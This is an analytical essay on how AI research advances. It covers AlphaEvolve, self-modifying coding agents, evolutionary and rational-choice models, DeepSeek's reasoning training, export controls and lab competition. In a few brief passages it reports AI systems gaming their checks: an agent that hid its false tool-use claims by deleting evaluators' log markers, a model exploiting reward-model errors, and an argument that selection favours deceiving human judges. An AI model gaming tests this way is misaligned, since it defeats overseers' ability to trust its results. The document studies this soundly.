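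Some of the methods have worked on larger models. Muon helped to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Jordan also applied the October 2024 program to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 of that size for $233 instead of $576, cutting the cost by a factor of 2.5. The same program was about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline on the small model, which means that much of the gain remained when the model was twelve times larger. Jordan expects some other methods not to scale, especially those that add structure to the network. The contest also can't reward a method that helps only large models, and Gundlach and colleagues attributed most past efficiency gains to changes whose value grows with scale.

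The economics of the contest differ even more from those of a frontier laboratory. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's price of about 73 dollars for three hours on eight H100s, so a 1.43-minute run costs less than 60 cents, apart from set-up. At that price, it often makes more sense to try an idea than to work out beforehand whether it will succeed, so the contest favours trial and selection over planning. A laboratory can work this way in its small experiments but not in a training run that costs many millions of dollars. The contest also provides little evidence about investment, since the contributors mostly wanted recognition or enjoyment, and some paid for their own computing.

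The public code would allow a better test of how well the gains transfer. Judging by Jordan's prices, running all 82 programs once with 1.5 billion parameters would cost less than 50,000 dollars. The contest would be a much better guide to frontier research if the recent inventions kept their savings at that size than if only Muon and the early imports did.

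## AI systems that generate and select their own variants

Some agents in the speedrun changed a program, measured the result and built on whatever worked. Google DeepMind had already made a general tool for this kind of search. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes variants of a program and an automatic test selects among them. This is close to an evolutionary model running as software, but people still choose the problem and the budget, and a rational-choice model explains those choices.

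### How AlphaEvolve works

A user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and gives it one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It takes a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with several others as sources of ideas.
2. It combines these programs, their scores and any background from the user into a prompt.
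3. A language model replies with edits, which turn the parent into a new program.
4. The evaluation function scores the new program, and promising ones enter the database, where they can become parents.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to produce many candidates and a stronger one, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to occasionally suggest better ones. The system can run easy tests first, so that only promising candidates reach the longer ones, which may take around 100 hours of computing. Its database also preserves variety, so an unusual program with a middling score can survive long enough to lead to a better one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to software for computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of the differences the database tracks.

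AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used the same kind of cycle on a smaller scale.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| **What it changes** | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| **Time to test a candidate** | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| **Candidates needed** | Millions | Thousands |
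| **Benefit from a larger language model** | None | Yes |

If a stronger language model makes better guesses, the search needs fewer tests. But the two systems worked on different problems, so the drop from millions of candidates to thousands is only a rough guide to this effect.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires.

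### Gains in Google's data centres and model training

A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while its processors still have room, and the spare capacity then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced a formula for deciding which machine should get each job. If a job would take a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's priority is

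$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

The last two terms penalise uneven use of the two resources. A machine on which the job would take 20 per cent of each scores −2.4, while one on which it would take 10 per cent of the processing capacity and 40 per cent of the memory scores −4.75, so the job goes to the first. Google recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources worldwide after adopting the formula.

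AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication routine 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the routine had taken only about 5 per cent of training time, so no improvement to it could have saved more than that. At the threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1 per cent gain equals about three days of progress. The saving in staff time was more striking, because the search took days and engineers had previously needed months.

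AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention routine by 32 per cent and found a small simplification in a chip design, though Google's existing design software caught it independently. Google measured all these gains itself. The scheduling result is the most convincing, because it held up on workloads that the search had not used and again after deployment.

### What selection adds

To test whether evolution mattered, Novikov and colleagues ran a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the language model the same starting program every time. Its attempts were like independent draws, so it could find a good program by chance but could not build on it. With the same computing budget, this version did worse on both test problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The results are shown as curves averaged over three runs, without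 figures for the size of the difference.

Results also got worse when the background information was left out, and when only a small language model was used. Building on earlier programs and making informed changes therefore both helped. The experiment doesn't show how much choosing good parents contributed, because the simplified version had no growing pool of programs. Picking parents at random from the pool would separate the benefit of selection from that of accumulating changes.

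Other developers soon copied the method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a fourth, which its developers say matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. An evolutionary model predicts this kind of imitation after a successful trial, though a rational firm would also copy a method that had worked.

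### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves a program the user chooses, while its own search procedure mostly stays fixed. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of each change.

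The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent studies records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its program, while the language model stays the same. If the modified agent works and can still edit code, it joins an archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

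After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. Two simplified versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in coding skill couldn't help with later modifications. In the other, each agent built on the most recent version, with no archive to return to.

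*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare several records of task attempts before it edits itself. Suppose a failed task depends on ten features of the agent, one of which is faulty. From that failure alone, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right feature to repair. If the same fault caused a second task to fail, and only two features are involved in both tasks, the chance rises to one in two. An agent can also compare its own attempt with a successful attempt by an agent from another line of descent.

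| System | Language model | Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini for the tests | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

These are the developers' own results, and the two systems are hard to compare because they use different language models. The top score among many agents on a benchmark is also likely to be partly due to luck. However, Liu and colleagues report that their evolved program also worked with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used it to score 96.9 per cent on Polyglot. The gains still come from software around a finished model, so they don't show that AI systems can design and train a better model.

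HGM, which came between these two systems, chooses the agent to modify next by the combined scores of that agent and all its descendants. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, explains why descendants matter. He models AI designs as a branching tree in which each AI designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each one gets for reproduction. Suppose one line of designs alternates between growing fourfold in one generation and staying the same size in the next, while another grows 2.5-fold every generation. The first line leads after one generation, but after ten the second is about nine times as large.

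In Fisher's theorem, selection alone raises average fitness. Harris shows that average fitness may not rise when AIs design their successors, because a successful AI may design worse ones. But fitness approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of producing a line of faithful copies. Keeping an archive of old agents offers similar protection, because the original agent is still available after a bad modification.

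### Three speeds of adaptation

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much faster a population adapts when its members can learn and search. Each member chooses between two actions. The first succeeds with probability $p$ and the second succeeds whenever the first fails. Members who choose the wrong action leave no offspring, so a population that always made the same choice would eventually die out. It grows fastest when a fraction $p$ of its members choose the first action. If a fraction $f$ choose it instead, the growth lost per generation is

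$$R = p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". Near the best behaviour, it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between $f$ and $p$, so halving the gap cuts the regret to about a quarter.

In the main example, $p$ suddenly rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best. The two measures of speed are the long-run rate at which regret declines and the number of generations needed to reach a target.

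| Type of adaptation | How the population changes | Rate of decline | Generations to remove 99% of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Well-adapted members leave more descendants | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The others also learn, closing 10% of their gap each generation, and pass this on | 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed | They also try one variant each generation before learning | 0.82 | 6.2 |

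Darwinian adaptation takes long mainly because well-adapted members are rare at the start. Learning avoids this wait because every member can improve. But if learning closed less than about 8 per cent of the gap each generation, Lamarckian adaptation would be slower in the long run than Darwinian adaptation.

An agent can also generate $n$ variants at a time, and an evaluator then keeps the best. Each variant closes a random share of the remaining gap, between zero and a maximum $\rho$. On the easiest problems, where $\rho=1$, search adds

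$$2\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1n\right)\approx 2\ln n+1.15$$

to the rate of decline. The sum in brackets is the one that gives the expected number of records in $n$ trials. It appears here because the logarithm of the improvement has an exponential tail, so the best of $n$ attempts grows with $\ln n$. The factor of 2 comes from the square in the regret.

On harder problems, even the best variant leaves part of the gap open, and search cannot add more than $-2\ln(1-\rho)$. If $\rho$ is 0.5, this limit is about 1.4. A million variants would then add only about as much as doubling an already large number of variants adds on an easy problem.

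Every variant helps in the model, which overstates the benefit of search. Most ideas in the speedrun failed. If only one variant in ten helped, an agent would need to try about ten times as many to get the same benefit.

### How much search to buy

Suppose learning costs one unit per generation and each variant costs $c$. The total cost of reaching a demanding target is then roughly proportional to

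$$\frac{1+cn}{\kappa_L+2G_n(\rho)},$$

where $\kappa_L$ is the rate from learning alone and $2G_n(\rho)$ is what search adds. Another variant is worth buying as long as it raises speed by a larger percentage than it raises the cost of a generation. The table uses this formula and assumes that learning closes 10 per cent of the gap.

| | Easy problem ($\rho=1$) | Harder problem ($\rho=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
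| **Best number of variants when each costs 0.05** | 9 | 5 |
| **Best number when each costs 0.005** | 54 | 15 |
| **Gain in speed from the lower cost** | 60% | 14% |

Lower costs justify more search on both problems, but they speed up progress much more on the easy one. If $\rho$ is small enough, the best number of variants is zero.

The rational-choice model therefore describes how much a laboratory invests in search, and the evolutionary model describes how chance and selection determine what the search finds. To calculate the best budget, however, a laboratory must know $\rho$, the most that one good idea could achieve. In new research it may be able to learn $\rho$ only by searching, so deep uncertainty remains. A laboratory that cares only about speed, perhaps because of a rival, would run as many variants in parallel as it could afford.

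*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a firm that tests candidates one at a time. A predictive model estimates each candidate's chance of success, and the firm tests the most likely first. It stops at the first success, or when the next test would cost more than its expected return. If success is worth 1 million dollars and a test costs 50,000, the firm tests only candidates with at least a 5 per cent chance. If a test costs 5,000, the cutoff falls to 0.5 per cent.

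In this model, better predictions lead to more discoveries from fewer tests, but a firm may miss these gains if it can't test enough candidates. Agrawal and colleagues also find that faster tests help a firm that tests candidates one by one more than a firm that tests many at once, because it can use each result to decide whether to continue. AlphaEvolve benefits from fast tests for a related reason, which is that slow tests limit how many improvements can build on one another in the available time.

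Their firm is closer to a pure rational-choice model because it ranks candidates before testing them. AlphaEvolve makes informed guesses but mostly identifies the good ones by running them.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.6, but the evaluator rewards behaviour close to 0.7. Agents that start at 0.4 improve until they reach 0.6 and then get worse, although their scores keep rising. They settle at 0.7, where their regret is about 28 per cent of its original level, and they get there sooner with more search.

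Natural selection can eventually correct this, because members whose behavior is truly best leave more descendants. But regret would then halve only about every 15 generations, and even more slowly if the evaluator's error is smaller. For an AI company, the counterpart might be customers gradually abandoning a product that does well on benchmarks but poorly in use.

In tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluators used markers in a log to detect whether an agent had falsely claimed to use a tool. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers.

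Harris similarly argues that if deceiving human judges adds to an AI's reproductive success, selection favours deception as well as real ability. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of human judgement. That would remove one kind of error, but the deleted markers show that agents can also cheat an automatic test if they can tamper with it.

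### Does cheap checking predict the direction of progress?

Both models imply that AI will advance fastest where people or machines can check results cheaply and reliably. A rational firm expects a higher return from research there, and an evolutionary search can compare more variants for the same money. AI should therefore improve faster at mathematics and code than at research whose value takes years or expert judgement to establish.

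If correct, OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026 would be the most dramatic support from mathematics. According to Lo and Zhao, the company said that about 10,000 agents had found a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI said the agents shared promising results and took about 88 hours to find the solution, then 17 more to write and check it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof proves its formal statement, but mathematicians must still judge whether that statement matches the prize problem. These details come from OpenAI, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

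In code, the Polyglot scores and Google's deployed software support the same conclusion. But researchers chose these problems partly because a computer could score them. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that require manual experiments, so its successes can't show that it would have done worse on research that is harder to score.

Evidence from such research is much thinner. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery and spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A good evaluation function was hard to write, even if it was easy to run. In the speedrun, too, the timing test alone would not have shown that some of the agents' improvements were brittle.

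In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its models overtook human researchers, which suggests progress beyond easily scored tasks. But no common scale exists for comparing this gain with progress in mathematics or code, so the result doesn't show which field is advancing faster.

The evidence therefore only weakly supports the forecast of direction, and it doesn't distinguish between the two models. DeepMind chose to concentrate on mathematics, computer science and system optimisation because they allow automatic scoring, as a rational-choice model predicts. But the choice also followed FunSearch's success with similar problems, which fits an evolutionary model.

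A field whose results suddenly became easy to check would provide better evidence for comparing the two models. Progress there should speed up soon afterwards, while similar fields without a new checking method continue as before. If laboratories had funded the method because they expected these gains, that would favour a rational-choice model. An evolutionary model would fit better if the method came from elsewhere and most laboratories entered the field only after someone else had succeeded.

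## Reasoning models and DeepSeek: a change of direction, 2024–2026

AlphaEvolve uses automatic checks to choose among programs. From 2024, laboratories used similar checks to train language models. They gave a model problems with known answers, let it work through each one at length, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct results. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), accuracy rose smoothly with the compute used for this training and with the compute used for each answer. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for the best American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

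Until then, progress had come mostly from larger pre-training runs, in which a model learns to predict text. A rational-choice model explains the move to reasoning models as laboratories shifting spending at the margin because pre-training was bringing smaller returns. An evolutionary model explains it as one of several variants succeeding and other laboratories then copying it.

### Learning from checkable problems

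OpenAI did not publish its method. It also hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training starts from V3-Base, a pre-trained model, which writes 16 answers to each question. A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs submitted code against tests, and gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The training then makes that answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

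$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the 16 answers and $s$ is their standard deviation. If four answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The numerator is the same comparison with the average as in the selection equation, so the training is itself a form of selection among lines of reasoning.

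If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model with a 15.6 per cent chance of solving each problem, the starting score on the AIME, would produce at least one right answer in about 93 per cent of its groups of 16. With a 1 per cent chance, it would do so in only 15 per cent. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, while those with 32 billion or more did well. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes to a podcast with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, goes further and claims that reasoning models could have appeared only after GPT-4.

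R1-Zero, the first version, improved its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had shown it how to check its work. The final model, R1, reached 79.8 per cent after further training to make it more readable and helpful. DeepSeek put the cost of this training at 294,000 dollars, or 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of the roughly 2.8 million it had reported for V3.

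More computation per answer would have achieved little without the training. When GPT-4o answered each AIME problem 64 times and only its most common answer counted, its score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. DeepSeek argues that the gain was small because independent attempts can't build on one another.

The gains also varied with how easily a program could check the results. V3 had the same pre-training as R1, followed by conventional training. R1 doubled V3's AIME score, from 39.2 to 79.8 per cent, but raised the score on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified only from 42.0 to 49.2. DeepSeek attributes the small gain to slow tests, which had kept it from using much reinforcement learning on software tasks. This is better evidence than AlphaEvolve's successes for the forecast that AI advances fastest where results are easy to check, because it compares different fields within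 one project.

### Forecasts made before o1

In July 2023, 14 months before o1, Villalobos and Atkinson published estimates of how far extra computation per answer could replace a larger training run (*Trading off compute in training and inference*).

| Kind of task | Increase in compute per answer | Training compute saved, at equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
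| Tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

A later comparison supports the first row. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the larger models reached a given score on difficult science questions with 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match it, about 14 times as many. The increase in inference compute was probably smaller, since a smaller model usually uses less compute per token.

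Exchange rates like these are what a rational-choice model needs. Suppose performance depends on $T^aI^b$, where $T$ is training compute and $I$ is compute per answer, and the model will give $n$ answers over its lifetime. The cheapest way to reach a given performance satisfies

$$\frac{T}{nI}=\frac{a}{b}.$$

If 30 times as much compute per answer replaces a tenfold larger training run, $a/b$ is about 1.5, and training should take about 60 per cent of the total. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, published in early 2024, used a model of this kind to conclude that laboratories should spend similar amounts on training and on running their models.

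The same reasoning led Villalobos and Atkinson to expect, wrongly, that widely deployed models would use little computation per answer, while more capable and expensive versions stayed out of general use. A popular model answers so many questions that its owner has a strong reason to keep the cost of each answer low. But OpenAI put o1-preview into ChatGPT on the day it announced the model, though with a weekly limit on messages. Enough customers were willing to pay for better answers, and a calculation that holds performance constant omits that demand.

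Villalobos and Atkinson also expected few economically important tasks to be easy to check. But they had in mind systems that check many attempts each time someone uses them. In reinforcement learning, the checks are needed only during training, and the model can then work on problems that have no checker. Programming, where tests can catch many mistakes, also turned out to be a very large market. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than 65 billion dollars after the general release of Claude Code in May 2025.

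### A foreseeable direction and an unforeseen method

Published work anticipated the eventual direction more closely than the method. In August 2024, a month before o1, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model* reported that extra computation per answer could let a small model beat one 14 times larger on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. It studied two main techniques. In one, a second model (a process reward model) scores each step of the reasoning, and the scores guide a search for better answers. In the other, the model adapts its answers to the question.

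DeepSeek tried process reward models and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step of general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which then needed retraining. They had no more success with Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to plan its moves in Go. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game, so the researchers limited the number of branches, but the search then got stuck on answers that small changes couldn't improve. DeepSeek succeeded with the simpler method of rewarding correct final answers, although it cautions that its failures do not prove the alternatives unworkable.

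This sequence of trials fits an evolutionary model, but they were far from blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the R1 project as a graph, traces the project's origin to the time needed to gather worked examples from people. DeepSeek's researchers also suspected that human examples would limit what a model could discover. They tested their approach on a model with 30 billion parameters before paying for the full-sized run, much as laboratories do when they use scaling laws.

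OpenAI had also chosen a research direction without knowing how to make it work. When Brown joined the company in July 2023, he wrote that a general version of the search used in games could be worthwhile even if it made answers a thousand times more expensive. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, an interview after the launch, he recalled that the direction had looked promising but the path "was never clear".

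The dates don't fit the simplest rational-choice account, in which laboratories turn to other methods once returns to pre-training fall. Brown's move came only four months after the release of GPT-4. A far-sighted laboratory could have acted early, since scaling laws already implied diminishing returns. But as late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that larger initial training runs still improved models, though a growing share of the gains came from later stages.

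The return on the alternative changed more clearly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published in December 2023, had found improvements equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1 per cent of the cost. A laboratory that equated marginal returns would soon have adopted them. But some worked only on particular tasks, and nobody outside the laboratories knew how well reinforcement learning would scale. Most spending on reasoning models followed a successful demonstration, as an evolutionary model predicts, while OpenAI's earlier spending looks more like deliberate investment under deep uncertainty.

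Since then, laboratories have extended the method from contest problems to longer tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, its first reasoning models that could decide when to use tools and combine them (OpenAI 2025). Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Changes in hardware and software had therefore made running models about 1.8 times as efficient, as the theory of directed technical change predicts when the market for an activity expands.

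### Did export controls redirect DeepSeek's research?

In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. A second round of controls stopped sales of the H800 in October 2023. DeepSeek, which the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023, trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

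According to the theory of directed technical change, a shortage of chips should turn research towards saving compute if other inputs are poor substitutes for it. DeepSeek's models have several design features that save compute.

| Design | What it saves | Origin | First DeepSeek use | Use by laboratories with free access to chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic; V3 uses only 37 of its 671 billion parameters for each token | Google, 2017 | January 2024 | Mistral in 2023, Google in 2024, Meta in 2025 |
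| Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training method behind R1 | Memory and compute, by omitting a second large network that predicts rewards | DeepSeek | February 2024 | Mistral and many academic groups in 2025 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory needed to run the model on long texts | DeepSeek | May 2024 | Mistral in late 2025, but not Meta's Llama 4 |
| Multi-token prediction | Training data and running time | Meta, 2024 | December 2024 | Developed at one |
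| Training with eight-bit numbers | Memory and calculation time | Nvidia and others, from 2022 | December 2024 | Inflection AI in 2023 |

All of DeepSeek's versions appeared after both rounds of controls, but that order is weak evidence because the company didn't exist before the first round, which leaves no earlier record for comparison. Three of the five designs came from elsewhere, and unrestricted laboratories used every one of them in some form. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about their best models, so they may have adopted the two original designs more widely than the table suggests.

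A comparison with Meta further supports the theory. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta said it chose this simpler design to keep training stable. By the usual estimate of $6ND$ operations, training the model took about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations. DeepSeek's V3, a comparable model released five months later, took about $3.3\times10^{24}$, between 11 and 12 times fewer. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, five months of progress explains a factor of only 1.6. Meta had enough chips that it could use them less efficiently.

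But Mistral, a French company with unrestricted access to chips and much less money than Meta, released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, before DeepSeek did. A small budget can lead a company to choose this design, just as an export ban can.

The controls had limited communication between H800 chips, yet a mixture-of-experts model needs more of it, because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. The design would have been an odd choice if DeepSeek had simply been trying to save on communication. To work within the limit, its engineers reserved part of every chip for managing communication and restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. The controls therefore probably affected how DeepSeek adapted its design to the chips more than which design it chose.

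The R1 method doesn't look like a response to scarce compute either. It replaces human examples with millions of attempts by the model, so it saves labour and uses more computation.

### Other explanations for DeepSeek's efficiency

DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to save compute. In May 2024 it priced its V2 model so low that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices within weeks. Multi-head latent attention, introduced in V2, lowers the cost of serving customers, so it would have been valuable in a price war even without export controls. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that July that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

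DeepSeek's staff may have been unusually good at designing efficient models. High-Flyer had run large computing clusters for trading before it founded DeepSeek, and engineers with that experience might have produced efficient designs anywhere. This explanation is hard to test because the same engineers were also working under export controls.

In January 2025 OpenAI claimed to have seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' output. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI models, but denies adding such material deliberately in the last phase of pre-training. To show that its reinforcement learning method did not depend on copied reasoning, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's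 conventionally trained version. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning works without examples from o1, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's models contributed to R1's much higher score.

The shortage may also have been milder than one would expect from the controls. Companies in China could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and DeepSeek ran its pilot experiments for R1 on A100s, which High-Flyer had reportedly bought in large numbers before the ban. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

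These explanations could all be partly true, and one company's history can't separate them. A better test would use the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the second round of controls. It has more memory than the H100 but only about a seventh of its calculating speed, so the scarce resource was now arithmetic rather than communication. If research responds to prices, Chinese laboratories that relied on H20s should have started to favour designs that use more memory to save arithmetic, and laboratories elsewhere should not have.

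### How quickly others caught up

R1 arrived a little over four months after o1-preview. It matched the full version of o1 on the 2024 AIME, with 79.8 per cent against 79.2, but on a test of factual knowledge it scored 30 per cent against o1's 47. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released in late November 2024, had already solved 50 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 45 per cent for o1-preview. Google released a reasoning model that December, and Anthropic followed in February 2025.

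OpenAI had kept its method secret, so rivals could follow its general direction more easily than they could copy the method. DeepSeek published its method and made R1 an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters. It also showed how little computing power direct copying can require. Its researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47 per cent on the AIME. A model of the same size trained only to imitate 800,000 samples prepared with R1 reached 72.6 per cent. This technique, called distillation, gives a laboratory good reason to hide its model's reasoning.

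Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each period. The 17-month figure in the first row comes from the models' release dates.

| Period | Leading closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 |
| Reasoning | o1 | R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |

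The time open-weight models took to catch up roughly halved twice, but this trend rests on three data points and on benchmarks chosen partly by taste. If GPT-5.2 rather than Opus 4.5 represents the last period, they took six months. Developers can also train for public tests. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the chosen benchmarks, yet Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work.

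Estimates of the current lag do not show the same decline. In October 2025 Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of three months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the period since January 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points. The most recent measurement, from 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers only cyber capabilities, where the lag was six to seven months. These figures measure the distance from a moving frontier, whereas Cloutier and colleagues measured how long followers took to reach a fixed target. Followers can reach each old target sooner without getting closer to the leader if the leader also speeds up.

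Fast copying supports the evolutionary model's account of how methods spread, but it also gives a rational investor less reason to pay for new ones. If an improvement earns money only until rivals match it, then in the research-investment model with $\lambda=0.5$, halving the lead cuts the best research effort to a quarter and the growth rate to a half. Yet spending rose rapidly while the time to catch up fell. The value of each month in the lead may have grown faster than the lead shrank, or customers may stay with a product after rivals match its benchmark scores, as Anthropic's revenue suggests.

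If copying replaced much of the work of discovery, followers should also need fewer experiments and could spend more of their research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before their stock-market listings in January 2026. MiniMax devoted a relatively high share to final runs, but Z.ai did not. With only three companies to compare, Epoch AI considered the evidence inconclusive.

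## Competition between laboratories and the pauses of 2026

Rapid copying makes a new method less valuable to the laboratory that pays for it, yet AI laboratories kept raising their spending, perhaps because each feared falling behind the others. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s, and small changes in a model's assumptions can reverse its predictions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most valuable work, which provided an unusual test of these models.

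### How rivals affect research spending

In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), several firms race for a patent, and each pays for all its research at the start. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, changes one assumption, so that firms pay continuously and stop when one of them wins. Loury found that each firm spends less when it has more rivals, but Lee and Wilde found that it spends more.

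Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize of 100 million dollars, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A laboratory that spends $x$ million succeeds at a rate of $h=0.1\sqrt{x}$ per year, so spending 25 million gives an average wait of two years. If its rivals' combined rate is $a$, its expected profit is

$$\frac{100h}{0.1+a+h}-x \quad\text{(Loury)}, \qquad \frac{100h-x}{0.1+a+h} \quad\text{(Lee and Wilde)}.$$

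In the first formula, $x$ is a single payment, and in the second it is spending per year. When each laboratory chooses its best $x$ given the other's choice, each spends 12.3 million in Loury's race and 12.9 million a year in Lee and Wilde's. The results of the two models diverge when more laboratories enter.

| Laboratories | Spending by each, paid up front (millions) | Spending by each, paid yearly (millions) |
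|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 18.7 |

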